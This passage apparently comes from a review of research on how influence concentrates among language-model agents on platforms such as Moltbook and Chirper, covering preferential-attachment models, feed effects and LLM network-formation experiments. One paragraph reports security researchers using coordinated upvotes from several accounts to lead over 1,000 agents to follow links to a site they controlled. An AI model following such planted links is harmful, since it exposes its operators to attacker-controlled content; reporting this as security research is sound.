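Small changes in score can also change which agents count as supernodes. Suppose the top three agents score 0.50%, 0.49% and 0.30%. The largest gap comes after the second agent, so there are two supernodes. If the second agent's score falls to 0.39% the next day, the largest gap comes after the first agent and only one supernode remains, although the order hasn't changed. Some of the reported turnover may come from such shifts.

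Li, Li and Zhou say that the supernodes differed from day to day, but they don't report the overlap between daily lists or a rank correlation. Some daily turnover is unavoidable on a site where a post gets nearly all its comments within 24 hours. An agent that writes an equally popular post every third day would repeatedly enter and leave the daily top ten. Weekly rankings would remove most of this effect.

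### Thirty days of engagement and betweenness

Mukherjee and colleagues' data run to 26 February and cover 11,874 agents, so the top 1% is about 119 agents. That group accounts for 29% of all engagement and 46% of betweenness in the network that connects agents that acted together on the same post or comment. In the same network, the top 1% by number of ties hold only 12% of the ties. In two other versions of the network, the top 1% account for 58% and 65% of betweenness.

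Mukherjee and colleagues take the difference to mean that a small set of agents occupies the positions connecting the rest of the network. But betweenness is more concentrated than ties even in ordinary networks. For example, if two groups of five agents share one member, and everyone in a group is tied to everyone else in it, the shared agent has 8 of the 40 tie ends (20%) but all of the betweenness, because every path between the groups runs through it. To show that 46% is unusual, researchers would need to compare it with the betweenness in randomised networks where each agent keeps its number of ties.

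The row for eigenvector centrality, a score related to PageRank, also needs correcting. The top 1% of agents are listed as holding 0.02% of the total. This is impossible if they are the agents with the highest scores, because the top 1% on any score must hold at least 1% of the total. The figure may be a fraction printed as a percentage, or the top 1% may have been chosen by some other score. The betweenness figures don't have this problem, but a recalculation from the public data would be reassuring.

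Mukherjee and colleagues also describe the centralisation as accelerating, but their published shares pool all 30 days and so can't show whether concentration rose or fell.

The crawl may exaggerate the leaders' share of attention. The ten agents whose posts drew the most discussion received about 15,000 of its 101,500 comments, or 15%, compared with 1.9% in Li, Li and Zhou's data. The crawler found posts through the site's feeds, which favour popular ones, and it stored far fewer comments overall. Mukherjee and colleagues also credit a reply to the author of the post, while Li, Li and Zhou credit it to the author of the comment it answers. Some of the comments are a poor sign of an audience. One account in the top ten averaged 394 comments per post from fewer than two different commenters.

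The data link all ten of these agents, including eudaemon_0, and more than 2,300 others to the X account of Moltbook's creator. Mukherjee and colleagues explain that the creator made many agents to maintain and test the site. The site may also fill in this account for agents whose real owner is missing. If the links are genuine, one operator ran all ten of the most discussed agents, and changes in their order would be weak evidence about competition for influence.

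### Eight months of posts and a year of follows

De Marzo and colleagues cover a much longer period, from January to October, but their monthly cohorts are groups of posts, not agents. They found that attention to posts faded in the same way across months. The distribution of comments per post followed a power law at launch but was closer to a lognormal over the longer period, so the most discussed posts stand out somewhat less than a power law would predict. This doesn't show whether the same agents keep writing those posts, since ten popular posts could come from one author or from ten.

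The Chirper study's strength, by contrast, is that it tracks ties to agents. It follows 20,080 agents through 52 weekly networks from May 2023 to April 2024. By the end, they had made 824,505 follows, or about 41 each. In the first half of that year, the distribution of follower counts was close to a power law. By the last week, it had a broad peak at middling counts and a sharp drop at the top, so fewer agents had very large followings than the earlier curve would predict. The share of possible ties that existed and the share of ties that were mutual both rose.

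*Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* suggests that limits on attention produce this kind of bend in growing networks. The sampling could also contribute, because the researchers kept only English-language agents that had written at least 100 posts by the time of collection in summer 2024. An agent that gained many followers early but stopped before reaching 100 posts would be missing from every weekly network, as would the follows of short-lived agents. The filter also excludes empty accounts, so they can't have distorted the curve. The published results don't include the overlap between weekly top lists, so they don't show whether the most-followed agents of May 2023 were still ahead a year later.

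### Whether the findings conflict

One study of Moltbook finds that influence spreads out, and another finds that it is highly centralised. Most of this apparent disagreement arises because the studies ranked different things over different periods.

| Study | What it measures | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Li and Zhou | PageRank of agents | Single days and running totals over 12 days | Top shares fall, leaders change |
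| Mukherjee and colleagues | Engagement and betweenness of agents | 30 days pooled | Top 1% hold 29% and 46% |
| De Marzo and colleagues | Comments and upvotes on posts | Eight months | Attention fades the same way, largest threads less extreme |
| *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* | Follows between agents | 52 weeks, cumulative | Fewer very large followings than a power law predicts |

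In Li, Li and Zhou's data, writing was much more concentrated among a few agents than being answered was. The ten busiest commenters wrote about 44% of all comments and replies, while the ten agents that received the most got 1.9%. Holtz found a Gini coefficient of 0.839 for activity in the site's first days, which also measures how much agents wrote.

High concentration over a month is also compatible with daily turnover. Suppose that ten agents receive 30% of each day's comments. If they are the same ten for 30 days, they receive 30% of the month's comments. If ten new agents replace them every day, 300 agents share that 30%, and any ten of them receive 1%. A study could therefore estimate turnover without naming any agents by reporting the top-ten share by day and by month from the same records. Comparing Li, Li and Zhou's daily figures with Mukherjee and colleagues' monthly ones won't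 work, because the crawls and scores differ.

De Marzo and colleagues have published a long enough record to test turnover at the top directly. Researchers could rank authors each week by how many different agents commented on their posts, then compare the top 50 after one week, one month and three months. They would need to allow for gaps, since the crawler caught only about 85% of new posts from June onwards and the comments on the oldest posts are incomplete. Deleting a random 15% of posts from a well-covered week and ranking the authors again would show how much turnover the missing posts alone could produce.

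## How influence concentrates when no agent seeks it

Even if every agent on a platform were identical and none wanted followers, a few could still end up with most of the ties. The usual explanation is preferential attachment, in which newcomers are more likely to connect to agents that already have many ties, so an early lead keeps growing. Researchers can use the mathematics of this process to estimate how large a lead an ordinary agent can build without trying, and they need that estimate before treating a real account's lead as suspicious.

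### From word counts to networks

Herbert Simon described the process in 1955 to explain why a few words make up so much of any English text. In his model, a text grows one word at a time. With probability ρ, the next word is new. Otherwise, it repeats a word picked at random from the text so far, so a word that has appeared 50 times is 50 times as likely to come next as one that has appeared once.

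The first word has an extra advantage. If ρ is 0.1, the text repeats the first word for about ten words before a different one appears. *Simon's fundamental rich-get-richer model entails a dominant first-mover advantage* (2016) calculates that the first word ends up about 1/ρ times as common as the trend for the other words would suggest. It compares this with citations to a 1999 paper on scale-free networks and to 692 later papers with that phrase in their titles. The 1999 paper had 9.78 times as many citations as the trend implied, close to the predicted 9.46. Part of that lead may be deserved, since the later papers built on its ideas.

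Derek de Solla Price found in 1965 that a few scientific papers collect a large share of all citations, and in 1976 he explained this with a model of "cumulative advantage". *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication* (Newman, 2008) gives a general version. Each new paper cites m earlier papers on average, and its chance of citing a given paper is proportional to k + r, where k is that paper's current number of citations and r is a positive constant. Without r, a paper that started with no citations could never get one. The smaller r is compared with m, the more the choice depends on existing citations.

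The name preferential attachment dates from 1999, when Barabási and Albert independently proposed the same process for networks such as the web in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks*. Their model is the special case in which r equals m. They count both the ties an agent makes and those it receives, so a new agent starts with m ties instead of none.

### The growth law

One agent joins the network at each step and makes m ties to agents already there. The chance that a given tie goes to agent i is

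Π(i) = kᵢ / Σⱼ kⱼ

Each tie adds one to the counts of two agents, so after t steps the counts add up to 2mt. Barabási, Albert and Jeong, in *Mean-field theory for scale-free random networks*, treat an agent's count as growing smoothly at its average rate. With m new ties at each step, that rate is

dk/dt = m × k/(2mt) = k/(2t)

Rearranging gives dk/k = dt/(2t), and integrating both sides gives ln k = ½ ln t plus a constant. An agent that arrived at step s had m ties at that moment, which fixes the constant:

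k = m(t/s)^½

Every time the network quadruples in size, each existing agent's count doubles.

In a network that has grown to 10,000 agents, an agent that arrived at step 100 has m × √100 = 10m ties, while an identical agent that arrived at step 9,000 has about 1.05m. Each made m ties itself, so the early agent has received 9m ties from others and the late one only about 0.05m. The early agent did nothing to attract those 9m ties.

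### The gap between early and late arrivals

The same law gives a prediction for whole groups of agents. Divide the agents into quarters by order of arrival, and let u = s/t, which runs from 0 for the earliest agent to 1 for the latest. An agent then has m/√u ties, of which it has received m(1/√u − 1). In the first quarter, the average of 1/√u is

4 ∫₀^¼ u^(−½) du = 4

so an agent there has received 3m ties on average. In the last quarter, the average is 8 × (1 − √0.75) = 1.072, so an agent there has received 0.072m. The first quarter has therefore gained about 42 times as many ties per agent as the last.

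In Price's model, each new agent forms m ties on average, and its chance of choosing a given agent is proportional to the number of ties that agent has already received plus a constant r. Newman shows that an agent that joined after a fraction u of all agents has received r(u^(−β) − 1) ties on average, where the growth exponent β is m/(m + r). In Barabási and Albert's version, β is 0.5. If r is a ninth of m, β is 0.9, and the ratio of ties received by the first quarter of agents to join to those received by the last quarter rises to about 250.

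Barabási and colleagues also found that if newcomers choose among existing agents at random, an agent receives m ln(1/u) ties on average. The table shows the average number of ties received per agent in each case, as a multiple of m.

| Quarter of arrivals | Random choice | β = 0.5 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.39 | 3.00 | 3.76 |
| Second | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| Third | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
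| Last | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.015 |
| First divided by last | 17 | 42 | 252 |

Even when newcomers choose agents at random, the first quarter of agents to join gains 17 times as many ties per agent as the last quarter, because newcomers have had longer to choose them. So if the oldest quarter of accounts on a platform had ten times as many followers as the newest quarter, that would not be evidence of preferential attachment.

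Each quarter is a quarter of the agents in order of arrival, not a three-month period. On Moltbook, 184,909 agents had posted or commented by October, and at least 38,830 had already posted by 8 February, so the first quarter is roughly the accounts that became active in the first two weeks. If newcomers had followed Barabási and Albert's rule, those accounts would have received three-quarters of all ties. The real figure could be lower, because the model assumes that agents never leave, whereas most agents soon stopped taking part and an inactive account probably attracts few new ties.

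Newman tested the prediction on 2,407 papers about network theory published between 1998 and 2008. The first tenth had received 101 citations each on average, the next tenth 26, and the latest tenth 0.08. The curve matched the model well, although Newman had fitted r and the tail exponent only to the overall distribution of citations, not to the dates. Research on adult neural stem cells showed no first-mover effect. Newman's explanation is that it was a branch of an established field, so its earliest papers were never the only ones available to cite. A new submolt on an established site is in a similar position, because its first authors compete with accounts that agents already know from elsewhere on the site.

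### From growth to the top 1%

The growth exponent also determines how much the leaders hold. Since early agents have the most ties, an agent has more than x ties if it arrived early enough, at u < (m/x)^(1/β). The fraction of agents with more than x ties therefore falls as a power of x, and the fraction with exactly x ties falls as x^(−α), where

α = 1 + 1/β

A growth exponent of 0.5 gives a tail exponent α of 3, and 0.9 gives about 2.1. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives the share W of the total that the top fraction P holds:

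W = P^((α−2)/(α−1))

When the power-law exponent α is 3, the top 1% of agents hold 0.01^0.5, or 10%, of all ties. When α is 2.1, they hold 66%. No agent in either network seeks influence, and the two networks differ only in how much weight newcomers give to existing ties.

The top 1% of agents in Mukherjee and colleagues' Moltbook data accounted for 29% of engagement. A pure power law with an exponent of about 2.4 would give the same share. Barabási and Albert estimated exponents between 2.1 and 4 for networks of film actors, web pages, power lines and scientific citations. Engagement includes repeat comments, so it isn't the same as ties. Still, 29% is well within the range that ordinary growth can produce.

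### Weaker and stronger preference

In the models so far, an agent with ten times as many ties has about ten times the chance of getting the next one. The attachment kernel, which gives that chance as a function of existing ties, is a straight line. *Connectivity of Growing Random Networks*, by Krapivsky, Redner and Leyvraz, studies kernels proportional to k^γ instead, where k is the number of ties an agent has. If γ is 0.5, an agent with 100 times as many ties has only ten times the chance. For any positive γ below 1, the distribution of ties falls off faster than a power law, so no agent gets extremely far ahead. If γ is above 1, a single agent ends up connected to nearly every other.

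In *Organization of Growing Random Networks*, Krapivsky and Redner also calculated how the most connected agent's number of ties grows with the size of the network. The table applies their formulas to a network that grows from 10,000 agents to 1 million.

| Kernel | Ties of the largest agent grow as | Increase over this growth |
|---|---|---|
| No preference (γ = 0) | ln t | 1.5 times |
| Sublinear (γ = 0.5) | (ln t)² | 2.25 times |
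| Linear, tail exponent 3 | t^½ | 10 times |
| Superlinear (γ above 1) | t | 100 times |

When γ is above 2, the first agent can receive every tie that ever forms. According to Krapivsky and Redner's formula, the chance of this is about 27% when γ is 3.

Researchers often can't tell from real data whether a kernel is linear or slightly below linear, because the two give similar distributions over the observable range. Krapivsky and Redner found that either kind could account for the 8,904 citations of the most cited paper in a set of 783,339.

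These results also depend on a steady supply of newcomers. Barabási and colleagues simulated a network with a fixed number of agents, in which a random agent makes each new tie and prefers well-connected partners. A few agents pulled ahead at first, but their numbers of ties evened out over time because each agent made about as many ties as any other, and those ties counted towards its attractiveness. If only ties received had counted, early leads would have lasted. This matters for Moltbook, where only a few tens of new agents a day were joining in by October while existing agents still wrote thousands of posts.

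### Agents that differ in their appeal

Barabási and Albert's model makes age nearly everything, yet some late arrivals overtake older ones. Newman notes that Adamic and Huberman looked for a first-mover advantage among websites and found none. Bianconi and Barabási, in *Competition and multiscaling in evolving networks*, therefore gave each agent a fitness η, a fixed number that multiplies its ties:

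Π(i) = ηᵢkᵢ / Σⱼ ηⱼkⱼ

An agent's ties then grow as m(t/s)^(η/C), where C depends on how fitness varies across the population. If fitness is spread evenly between 0 and 1, C is about 1.255.

Suppose one agent arrives at step 100 with a fitness of 0.4 and another arrives at step 1,000 with a fitness of 0.9. Their growth exponents are 0.32 and 0.72. The newcomer catches up at about step 6,300, and by step 10,000 it has 5.2m ties while the older agent has 4.3m.

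Fitness includes anything that makes an agent attract ties faster, such as useful answers, a posting schedule that keeps it visible or a deliberate campaign for followers. A high fitness therefore shows that something besides age and existing ties is helping the agent attract ties, but doesn't identify the cause. *Preferential attachment mechanism of complex network growth* (2018) points out that the model also assumes that fitness never changes. This is a poor assumption for an agent, because its operator can change its underlying model or its instructions overnight.

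The effect on the leaders depends on how rare high fitness is. If agents close to the maximum fitness are rare enough, the fittest one keeps a fixed share of all ties, however large the network becomes. Bianconi and Barabási, in *Bose-Einstein condensation in complex networks*, compare this to the particles of a cold gas collecting in the lowest energy state. Otherwise, the leader's share shrinks. After 100-fold growth, the leader keeps a tenth of its former share if all agents are equally fit, and about 40% if fitness is spread evenly between 0 and 1. An early start alone can't explain a leader that keeps its whole share through such growth, unless the kernel is superlinear.

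### Copying

Newcomers can favour popular agents without knowing which ones are popular. Krapivsky and Redner describe a network in which each newcomer picks an existing agent at random. The newcomer follows the chosen agent with probability 1 − c, and otherwise follows whoever that agent follows.

If there are N agents and A has j followers, the newcomer picks A and stays with it with probability (1 − c)/N. It picks one of A's followers and copies that follow with probability cj/N. The total chance that A gains a follower is

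(1 − c + cj) / N

An agent's chance of gaining the newcomer rises linearly with its follower count j, as in preferential attachment, even though newcomers never look at follower counts. In a network of 1,000 agents with c = 0.5, an agent with 50 followers has a 2.55% chance of gaining the newcomer, while an agent with one follower has a 0.1% chance.

In this model, the growth exponent equals c. Copying half the time reproduces Barabási and Albert's tail exponent of 3, and copying nine times out of ten reproduces the case with a 250-fold gap between the first and last quarters.

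The copying on the public wiki was similar. Agents chose names and phrases roughly in proportion to how often they saw them, and Simon's model has the same rule for words that have already appeared.

### Luck

All of these formulas describe averages. Preferential attachment reproduces the overall distribution of citations well, but *Topics in social network analysis and network science* (2014) stresses that the model is not meant to predict which paper becomes popular.

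The Pólya urn model shows how chance can give one of two identical agents far more followers than the other. Suppose that agents A and B start with one follower each, and every newcomer follows one of them with a chance equal to that agent's share of the followers. If the first newcomer follows A, A's chance of getting the next one rises from one half to two thirds. After many newcomers, A's share settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. One agent ends up with at least three times as many followers as the other in half of runs, and with at least nine times as many in a fifth of them. If newcomers tossed a coin instead, A's share after 1,000 of them would be between 47% and 53% in about 95% of runs.

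The earliest choices matter most because a lead becomes harder to reverse as followers accumulate, which researchers call lock-in. When A leads by seven followers to three, B still has a 9% chance of finishing ahead. When A leads by 70 to 30, B's chance is less than one in 10,000, although A's share is the same.

In a large network, luck can also give agents that arrive at about the same time very different numbers of ties. Suppose each newcomer makes one tie and the network has reached 10,000 agents. Agents that arrived around step 100 have ten ties on average. By Krapivsky and Redner's calculation, the chance that one of them has exactly k ties is 0.1 × 0.9^(k−1). About 10% have only the tie they made themselves, and about 5% have 30 or more. An agent with three times the average for its age is therefore not unusual, even when all the agents are identical.

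### What the feed shows

On many platforms, agents mostly discover each other through a feed, and a ranked feed can concentrate attention even if the agents have no preference for popular posts. Suppose a feed shows the 20 posts with the most comments, and every day 10,000 agents each comment on one of them at random. Each post in the feed gains about 500 comments a day, which keeps it there, and every other post gains none. In the records, this would look like an extreme preference for popular posts, even though the agents chose at random.

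Moltbook's "hot" feed, where some posts stayed on top for more than 17 days, may have worked somewhat like this for a time, although The Decoder reported that it was meant to rotate posts by freshness and engagement. An agent that checked the site every 30 minutes would have had more than 800 chances to see such a post. Researchers at the security company Zenity Labs, who discovered the stuck posts, think this is why some of them drew so many comments, including over 113,000 on one post. Most posts on the site lose their audience within a day, so the stuck posts had an advantage that almost no others had.

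Repeat comments from the same agent don't raise an author's in-degree, but a post that stays visible for weeks can still bring its author new commenters as more agents join.

Operators can also start this process deliberately. The Zenity researchers ran several accounts and used coordinated upvotes to make their own posts visible. Within a week, more than 1,000 agents had followed links in those posts to a site the researchers controlled. Anyone looking only at the later engagement could have mistaken it for ordinary popularity.

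The design of a laboratory experiment can also affect how much exposure agents get. Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, found that already prominent types of agents attracted more ties in a network of 100 agents. But the software that proposed partners also took each type's prominence into account, so the result doesn't show how strongly the agents themselves would prefer prominent partners.

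### Experiments with people

Platform records rarely show whether popularity causes more popularity or whether good posts keep attracting votes. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by setting the initial popularity themselves or by running the same process several times.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did the latter in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, often known as the Music Lab experiment. They invited 14,341 people to a website with 48 songs by little-known bands. Visitors could listen to, rate and download the songs. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were randomly divided among eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with no downloads.

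Downloads were more unequal in the worlds with visible counts, and the winners differed from world to world. One song, "Lockdown" by 52metro, ranked 26th among visitors who saw no counts, but first in one world and 40th in another. Since the songs were the same and the experiment assigned visitors to worlds at random, the differences between worlds must have come from the early downloads that later visitors could see, much as in the urn model. Still, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, while songs in between could end up almost anywhere.

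The researchers also changed how visible the download counts were. One version of the site showed the songs in a random arrangement with their counts, and another listed them in order of downloads, like a ranked feed. The ordered list made success more unequal and less predictable.

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, randomly gave some new comments on a social news website one upvote, gave others one downvote and left the rest alone. The upvote raised the chance of further upvotes by 32%, a result that Zerhoudi and colleagues cite in comparing Moltbook with human platforms. It also raised the comments' final scores by about 25% on average. Other users largely corrected the downvotes by upvoting the affected comments, so the downvotes did no comparable lasting harm. Someone running several accounts could therefore use one well-timed upvote to attract real ones.

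These experiments show that visible popularity can cause further popularity among people. The effect may not hold for every kind of choice, and a language model may respond differently to a vote count.

### How to tell the variants apart

Every variant above, even random choice, predicts that agents will have unequal numbers of ties and that older agents will have more on average. A heavy tail rules out some mechanisms but does not identify a single one. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) notes that researchers often take a power law in a network as evidence of preferential attachment, because the two are so closely associated. However, copying produces the same power law without any attraction to popular agents, and processes that have nothing to do with networks can also produce a power law.

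Other features are more useful:

| Variant | Leader's share as the network grows | Can a late arrival overtake early leaders? | Who leads if the process runs again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Falls almost as fast as the network grows | Only by luck | Usually an early agent, with a small lead |
| Linear preference or copying | Falls more slowly | Rarely, and only by luck | An early agent, but not always the same one |
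| Superlinear preference | Stays about constant | Almost never once one agent dominates | One of the first agents, largely by luck |
| Differences in fitness | Falls slowly or stays constant | Yes, if it is fitter | Usually one of the fittest agents |

A slow fall in the leader's share can result from either copying or fitness. If newcomers copy nine times out of ten, the leader keeps about 63% of its share after 100-fold growth, compared with 40% in the fitness example.

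Past growth is a better test. Suppose two agents each have 100 followers, but one gained them in a month and the other in six. Under linear preference or copying, both should now gain followers at the same rate, because only the current count matters. If they differ in fitness, the agent that got there faster should keep growing faster. Researchers would need to compare agents with similar recent exposure, since a temporary place in a feed could also speed up one agent's growth.

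Newman compares each paper with others published at about the same time, which removes most of the advantage of age. One paper from 2006 had only 63 citations but was 7.2 standard deviations above the average for its date. The most cited paper in the data, with 2,623 citations, was 7.1 above. The same method would find a Moltbook agent that joined in September and had far more followers than others that joined that month, even if it had few compared with the early accounts.

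Copying and a direct preference for popular accounts can produce identical follower counts, so telling them apart requires data on who follows whom. If newcomers copy, they should often follow accounts already followed by an agent they have encountered. If they respond to the counts themselves, this overlap should be weaker after controlling for the accounts' popularity.

The effect of a ranked feed is the hardest to separate from the agents' preferences, because both send attention to the same accounts. To separate them, an experimenter could follow the Music Lab design and show identical agents the same posts in popularity order or in random order, with the vote counts visible or hidden. If concentration disappears when the order is random, the feed was causing it. If it persists in random order, but only when the counts are visible, the agents are responding to popularity itself.

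## How language-model agents choose whom to connect to

In an experiment, researchers decide what each agent sees, so they can study how it chooses connections without the influence of a ranked feed. In most such experiments, the network grows one agent at a time. A program starts a new copy of a language model, tells it about some or all of the existing members and asks it to pick a few to connect with. The researchers then compare the finished network with one in which newcomers followed a fixed rule, such as preferential attachment.

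### Names and connection counts

De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia ran an early experiment of this kind in *Emergence of Scale-Free Networks in Social Interactions among Large Language Models* (2023), using GPT-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. In the prompt, they told each newcomer that it had entered a virtual social network and had to connect to exactly m people on a list. The list showed each existing member's random three-character name and number of connections, and they shuffled its order each time. De Marzo and Garcia later worked on the eight-month Moltbook study.

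A handful of members ended up with nearly all the ties, far more than the leaders of real social networks have. The researchers then removed the tie counts, expecting newcomers to choose at random. Some members still became hubs, including late arrivals, because GPT-3.5 tended to choose certain names, which were strings of letters. To cancel out this bias, they reassigned the names among the members at every step.

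| | Names stay the same | Names change at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Counts shown | A few hubs take nearly all ties | Heavy tail, with older members ahead |
| Counts hidden | Heavy tail, but late arrivals can lead | Close to random choice |

A name that agents favour acts like fitness in Bianconi and Barabási's model. Accounts on real platforms keep their names, so the same bias could occur there, although a name like eudaemon_0 also carries meaning, unlike a name made of three random characters.

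De Marzo and colleagues conclude that with counts shown and names changing, the agents followed linear preferential attachment, as people do. But their estimate of the tail exponent, 1.93 ± 0.12 in a network of about 2,000 agents, suggests a stronger preference, since Barabási and Albert's linear rule gives an exponent of 3. An exponent near 2 requires an attachment probability that either rises faster than linearly with a member's count or is close to zero for members with only the ties they made on arrival. As direct evidence, De Marzo and colleagues added up the attachment probabilities for all counts up to k and found that the total grew roughly as k², as linear attachment predicts. But if the probability rose somewhat faster than linearly, the total would grow as, say, k^2.2, which is hard to distinguish from k² by eye.

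*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a paper on the validity of simulated societies, objects that these agents had no personalities and had to choose by explicit counts of ties, which people rarely see outside online platforms. Its experiment hid the counts and let agents talk one to one, so that friendships depended on impressions such as friendliness. Some agents still gained far more ties than others. This doesn't show that popularity attracted ties, since the friendliest agents could have become hubs because everyone liked them. The objection to visible counts also matters less for Moltbook, which displays follower counts.

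### Friends, similarity and shared contacts

Papachristou and Yuan (2024), in *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs*, gave newcomers more information by listing each member's connections by name in the prompt. An agent could work out who was popular but didn't see a count. They grew networks of 200 agents with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and measured how often newcomers chose one of the k most connected members. Random choice would do so k/200 of the time. Every model did so more often, and the three newer models did so more than GPT-3.5. When the researchers replaced the lists with counts, every model they tried produced star-like networks, with hubs much like those De Marzo and colleagues found.

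In the same paper, the comparison with random choice is better evidence that newer models favour hubs than the power-law exponents are. Papachristou and Yuan treat a larger exponent as a sign of more hubs when they compare models, but as a sign of fewer hubs when they compare a "school" setting with the standard prompt. A larger exponent means a thinner tail and therefore fewer hubs, so only the second reading is right.

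They also tested the models on real networks: Facebook friendships at three American universities, phone calls in Andorra, and calls and texts between a company's employees. For each selected person, they deleted one real tie and offered the model five or 15 candidates, including the person it had just removed. They then estimated how three features of a candidate affected its chance of being the model's choice:

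chance ∝ d^a × w^b × c^g

d is the candidate's number of connections, w is the number of attributes the two people share, and c is the number of contacts they have in common. The exponent a has roughly the same role as γ in the attachment kernels of the previous section, where 1 means linear preference.

| Network and model | Popularity (a) | Similarity (b) | Shared contacts (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
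| Caltech friendships, GPT-4o Mini | 0.34 | 2.13 | 0.44 |
| Caltech friendships, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Andorra calls, GPT-4o Mini | 0.54 | 3.47 | −0.09 |
| Company calls and texts, GPT-4o Mini | 1.38 | −0.85 | 0.87 |
| Company calls and texts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.71 | −2.44 | 1.13 |

Other things being equal, GPT-4o Mini was only about 2.2 times as likely to choose a candidate with ten times as many friends at Caltech, but 24 times as likely in the company. The company's similarity figures were negative because the only attribute was whether someone was a manager or a subordinate, and the models often connected subordinates to managers. Papachristou and Yuan rescaled the three features before fitting the formula, so the comparison with γ is approximate. Their table also has an error, since it lists the same coefficients and measure of fit for GPT-4o Mini at two universities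 with different numbers of students.

Agents also tend to connect to similar agents outside the laboratory. Hashemi and Macy found that agents on Chirper were 1.91 times as likely to follow agents whose posts already resembled their own.

### Choosing the most connected member

In most of these experiments, newcomers could see the whole network, which no agent on a large platform can do. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, showed each newcomer only 10 or 50 existing members, chosen at random. Their networks started with four members, all connected to each other, and grew to 1,500. In the prompt, they told each agent that it was a new member of a growing social network, listed the sampled members with their connection counts, and asked it to pick exactly two or five. They repeated each setting 30 times.

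The paper compares its results with simulated newcomers that followed preferential attachment and others that always chose the most connected members on the list. If a newcomer sees one member with 40 connections and 49 members with four each, preferential attachment gives the popular member a 17% chance of being chosen first, while the second rule always picks it first. Gemini 1.5 Flash's networks looked more like those produced by the second rule, especially when it saw 50 members. GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout behaved similarly, though Gemini's tendency was the strongest. The paper's abstract calls this preferential attachment, but in its own comparison the models preferred well-connected members more strongly than that rule predicts.

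Mehdizadeh and Hilbert suggest that the models may favor popular members, or may have used the only information they had. Their next experiment supports the second explanation at least in part. When they added one attribute, such as age, gender or political orientation, the models stopped automatically choosing the most connected members and often chose members similar to themselves instead. Politics and religion divided the networks most. Each newcomer saw 50 of the 350 members in these networks, so popularity was easier to spot than in the larger networks.

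The number of members shown to newcomers also limits how many ties any preference can give the leader. If every newcomer connected to the leader whenever the leader was among the members shown, the leader of a 1,500-member network would have about 220 ties if newcomers saw 50 members and about 60 if they saw ten. Those 60 ties are fewer than the roughly 67 that each of the four founding members would average under ordinary preferential attachment with two ties per newcomer. This would explain why Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found smaller differences between the rules with ten members shown.

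### Agents that decide how much to listen

Zhang and Krishnamurthy gave agents a reason to connect. Each agent holds one of five passages needed to answer a question, so it has to get the rest from others. The agents belong to two types, R and B, which differ in their language model or in the role their instructions assign. A network starts with two agents of each type and no ties. At each of 100 steps, the software that runs the experiment picks one of three events:

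- With a probability of 25%, a new agent joins and approaches three existing agents.
- With a probability of 25%, a new agent joins and three existing agents approach it.
- With a probability of 50%, nobody joins, and the software pairs existing agents three times.

Although the paper describes a testbed of 100 agents, these settings produce about 54 per network on average.

The approaching agent writes a paragraph to persuade another agent to work with it. The other agent sees this paragraph along with the sender's role, model name and passage. It can refuse, or grant up to the requested amount of text, extra rounds of conversation and reasoning effort. The software then rescales the grants made in that step so that the grants of each resource add up to 1. If all three listeners grant ten units of text, each tie gets a third, the same as if they had all granted 100.

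The paper draws ties from speaker to listener, so an agent with a large audience has a high outgoing weight. Follow networks usually draw ties the other way, from follower to followed.

### The feedback built into the software

The agents don't choose whom they meet. The software first picks a type and then picks an agent of that type at random. The chance that the next listener is of type R is

π = (W_R + 1.5 N_R) / (W + 1.5 N)

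Here W_R is the total weight that type R has received as a listener so far, N_R is the number of type-R agents, and W and N are the totals for both types. A similar formula, based on outgoing weight, selects the speakers. After 60 steps, W is 180, because each step adds one unit of each of the three resources. If type R has received 70% of that weight and there are 17 agents of each type, π is (126 + 25.5)/(180 + 51), or 66%, even if no agent prefers type R.

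Under these settings, an early lead fades slowly even if every listener gives every speaker the same weight. A type that happened to have 70% of the incoming weight at step 10 would still have about 58% at step 100, on average. The feedback also amplifies real preferences. If the agents' decisions would give type R 52% of the incoming weight when candidates are drawn equally from both types, the software's rule would eventually raise that share to about 55%.

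Zhang and Krishnamurthy describe the rule as a model of limited visibility, and a popularity-ranked feed has a similar effect. However, the published prompts don't tell agents how many ties anyone has, so agents could favour a persuasive speaker or a well-known model but couldn't favour an agent for having many ties. The rich-get-richer effect therefore comes from the software. It occurs only between types, because every agent of a given type has the same chance of selection.

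The paper also points to a slowly falling distribution of ties that differs from that of an Erdős–Rényi random graph, in which ties are placed at random. All the agents in such a graph are there from the start, so a growing network in which new agents choose their ties at random would be a fairer comparison.

### What the mean-field result assumes

To predict the long-run outcome, Zhang and Krishnamurthy track Θ, type R's share of incoming and outgoing weight. If Δ is type R's share of the weight added at the next step, then

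Θ(t+1) = Θ(t) + (Δ − Θ(t)) / (t + 1)

Each step adds one unit to a growing total, so it changes the share less than the step before. A mean-field analysis replaces the random Δ with its expected value, F(Θ). The share stops moving where F(Θ) = Θ, and the paper proves that it converges to a single such point.

The proof has three assumptions. The weight added at each step must be bounded, which rescaling guarantees. The expected change must depend only on the current shares, which might fail if agents became more persuasive as they learned from others. Finally, the process must have exactly one stable equilibrium, which is most of what the theorem is supposed to prove. To justify this last assumption, the paper defines a constant and shows that there is only one equilibrium whenever the constant is below 1. With the published settings, the constant is at least 1.6, so the test doesn't guarantee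 a single equilibrium. There may still be only one, since the test is stricter than necessary, and the shares do settle at 50% when all grants are equal.

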